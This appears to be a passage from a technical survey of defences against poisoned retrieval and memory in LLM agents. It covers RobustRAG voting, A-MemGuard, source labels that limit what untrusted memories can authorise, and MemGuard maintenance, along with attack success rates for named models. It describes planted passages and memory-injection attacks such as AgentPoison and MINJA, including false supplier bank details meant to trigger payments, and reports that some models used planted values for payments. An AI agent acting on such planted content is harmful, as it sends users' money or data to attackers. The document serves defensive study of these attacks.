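Instead of judging records one at a time, an agent can compare the answers they lead to. RobustRAG, from Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, has the language model answer separately from each retrieved passage and then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, this is a vote. Suppose the correct answer gets $A$ votes from the genuine passages and the most popular wrong answer gets $B$. An adversary with $k'$ planted passages can add at most $k'$ votes to the wrong answer, so the correct one is sure to win if

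$$A - B > k'.$$

RobustRAG's guarantee holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the adversary knows exactly how the defence works. For free text, RobustRAG counts the keywords in the answers generated separately from each passage, or adds up the model's probabilities for each possible next token.

In tests on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, both now old, the guarantee covered 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions when one passage in ten was planted. Actual attacks on short-answer questions succeeded much less often than the guarantee allows for. Their success rate fell from between 37% and 97% to at most 15%. Without an attack, accuracy on short questions stayed about the same in most cases, but the quality score for biographies, which draw on many passages, fell from 72 to 62 with Llama when the system combined keywords.

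The guarantee fails unless useful genuine passages outnumber planted ones. When five of ten passages were planted, it covered no questions, and in the PoisonedRAG experiments planted texts made up nearly all the results. In an agent's memory, one planted record may be enough to break the guarantee, because a fact such as an allergy may be in only one genuine record. Answering from each record separately also makes it hard to combine facts, such as the arrival time of one flight and the departure time of the next.

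Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. *ShieldRAG* (2026) reported that RobustRAG took 3.4 times as long with Llama 3.1 8B and made 11 calls to the model per question. TrustRAG, another defence, made three calls and took about twice as long as ordinary RAG, while the ShieldRAG defence made nine calls and took almost five times as long.

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to an agent's past experience. The agent reasons separately from each retrieved memory, and the software drops any memory whose reasoning differs too much from the rest. It stores the rejected reasoning as a lesson and compares later plans with it. The tests used GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama 3 model.

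| Attack and measure | No defence | With A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison on health records: retrieval | 100% | 0% to 2% |
| AgentPoison on health records: final result | 100% | 6% to 36% |
| AgentPoison on general questions: final result | 28% to 54% | 18% to 43% |
| MINJA on exam questions: final result | 66% to 67% | 23% to 26% |

The abstract's claim that A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95% fits only the first row. Without an attack, A-MemGuard raised accuracy in four of eight combinations of agent, model and retrieval method and lowered it in the other four, with changes from −12 to +14 points.

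A-MemGuard compares retrieved memories with one another, so it depends on having enough sound ones. When the health agent retrieved eight memories instead of two, the attack's final success rate fell from 42% to 4%. Zang and colleagues found that agents without such a check were safer when they retrieved fewer memories. A developer therefore can't simply combine A-MemGuard with retrieving fewer memories. If an agent retrieves only one memory, there is nothing to compare it with, and the adapted version of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard fails once planted records become the majority. The check could also wrongly flag a genuine exception to the usual pattern.

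Published success rates can make defences of this kind look better than they are. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran the same questions with and without an attack, and with and without a defence. They found that defences prevented some of the adversary's answers but also introduced new ones, and that the ranking of the defences depended on how they counted success. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) reviewed 21 evaluations of RAG defences. Several of these evaluations, including TrustRAG's, give no false-positive rate, so readers can't tell how much harmless content the defence discards.

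### Limiting what a memory may authorise

The defences described so far try to keep false records away from the model. Another approach lets the model read them but restricts what it can do as a result. Motwani (2026, *Ask, Forget, Repair*) tested this in November on six current models, each running a simulated office assistant for 60 sessions. For each model, outside documents contained 150 planted items, such as false bank details for a supplier. An attack succeeded if the agent later used a planted value to pay money or send data, or carried out a planted instruction.

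In one version, the model could see whether each memory came from the user or from outside, but the software didn't restrict how it used them. In another, the software let the agent use an untrusted memory in a draft, but not to start a payment or send data. If a request needed an untrusted value, the software showed the user the value and its source and asked for confirmation. The last three columns show the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user, in runs with no planted items.

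| Model | Attack success: no defence | Labels shown | Rules enforced | Completed alone: no defence | Labels shown | Rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
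| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Labels alone were almost enough for four models. When a trusted and an untrusted memory were both available, all six models chose the trusted one every time. When only an untrusted memory was available for a payment or transfer, Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and Gemini never used it, but Terra used it in 68% of cases and Llama in 99%. A developer who relies on labels therefore depends on how one model behaves, and the next version may behave differently.

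Enforcement requires the same number of extra exchanges with the user for every model, because that number depends on the facts. Each run had 15 legitimate facts from outside, and each fact required one exchange the first time an action needed it, which is 15 out of 105 requests, or 14%. Afterwards the software treated the fact as the user's own statement and didn't ask again.

The cautious models did worse with labels alone than with enforced labels because of how the software merged records. With labels alone, it combined the user's answer with older untrusted notes on the same subject and labelled the result untrusted, so the model later asked the same question again. The enforced version never merged trusted records with untrusted ones.

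The remaining weakness is that users can approve confirmations by mistake. All of the 5% of attacks that succeeded on Llama did so this way, with the simulated user making this mistake one time in ten. When that rate rose to one in two, 15% of the attacks succeeded. Motwani didn't test real people, who may become careless if they see frequent prompts. The planted texts were also simple and weren't designed to get around the rules. The software found memories by exact subject instead of by similarity, so the experiment doesn't show how well the defence works against false retrieval.

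Source labels also help with clean-up. When Motwani withdrew the malicious documents at the end of each run, 67% to 93% of the planted records that undefended agents had saved remained, because nothing connected them to the documents. With labels, none remained. But this clean-up would also delete any legitimate facts the agent had noted in the same session, and Motwani didn't count those.

Rules about actions don't protect against bad advice. A false preference for a hotel chain could still shape the list of hotels an agent recommends, and the user would then book one willingly. Microsoft found planted recommendations of this type in emailed links.

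### Accidents as well as attacks

Source labels and limits on authority do little about spurious retrieval. The record about the traveller's sister in Bergen came from the traveller, so the software treats it as fully trusted, even when it is retrieved for the wrong question. The confirmation step could catch an accidental error only if the value came from an outside source.

Separate memories prevent accidents as well as attacks. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of agents with shared state in which one user's data affected another's without any attacker. Metadata filters and rerankers that judge relevance can also remove stray records, though a planted record on the right subject will pass both. Voting helps when a stray record doesn't answer the question, because it then adds no vote. Hub tests find natural hubs as well as hostile ones, but some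 natural hubs are retrieved often because they are useful, so reviewing hubs is safer than deleting them.

The best evidence that a defence helps when there is no attacker comes from *MemGuard* (2026), which maintains the memory store and is a different system from A-MemGuard. A verifier judges each completed task, and MemGuard keeps the verdict with the record. It decides what to store, retrieve, merge and archive based on these verdicts and how often the agent has used each record. It outperformed ReasoningBank, the best competing memory system in the tests, in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The gains were 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points on terminal and software tasks and 3.5 to 7.9 on web tasks. Checking records only when the agent stored them helped less.

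This agrees with Xiong and colleagues' finding that agents improved when they stored only correct results. Such upkeep should also weaken planted records that make tasks fail. It would probably miss a planted preference for a hotel chain, because every resulting booking would count as a success.
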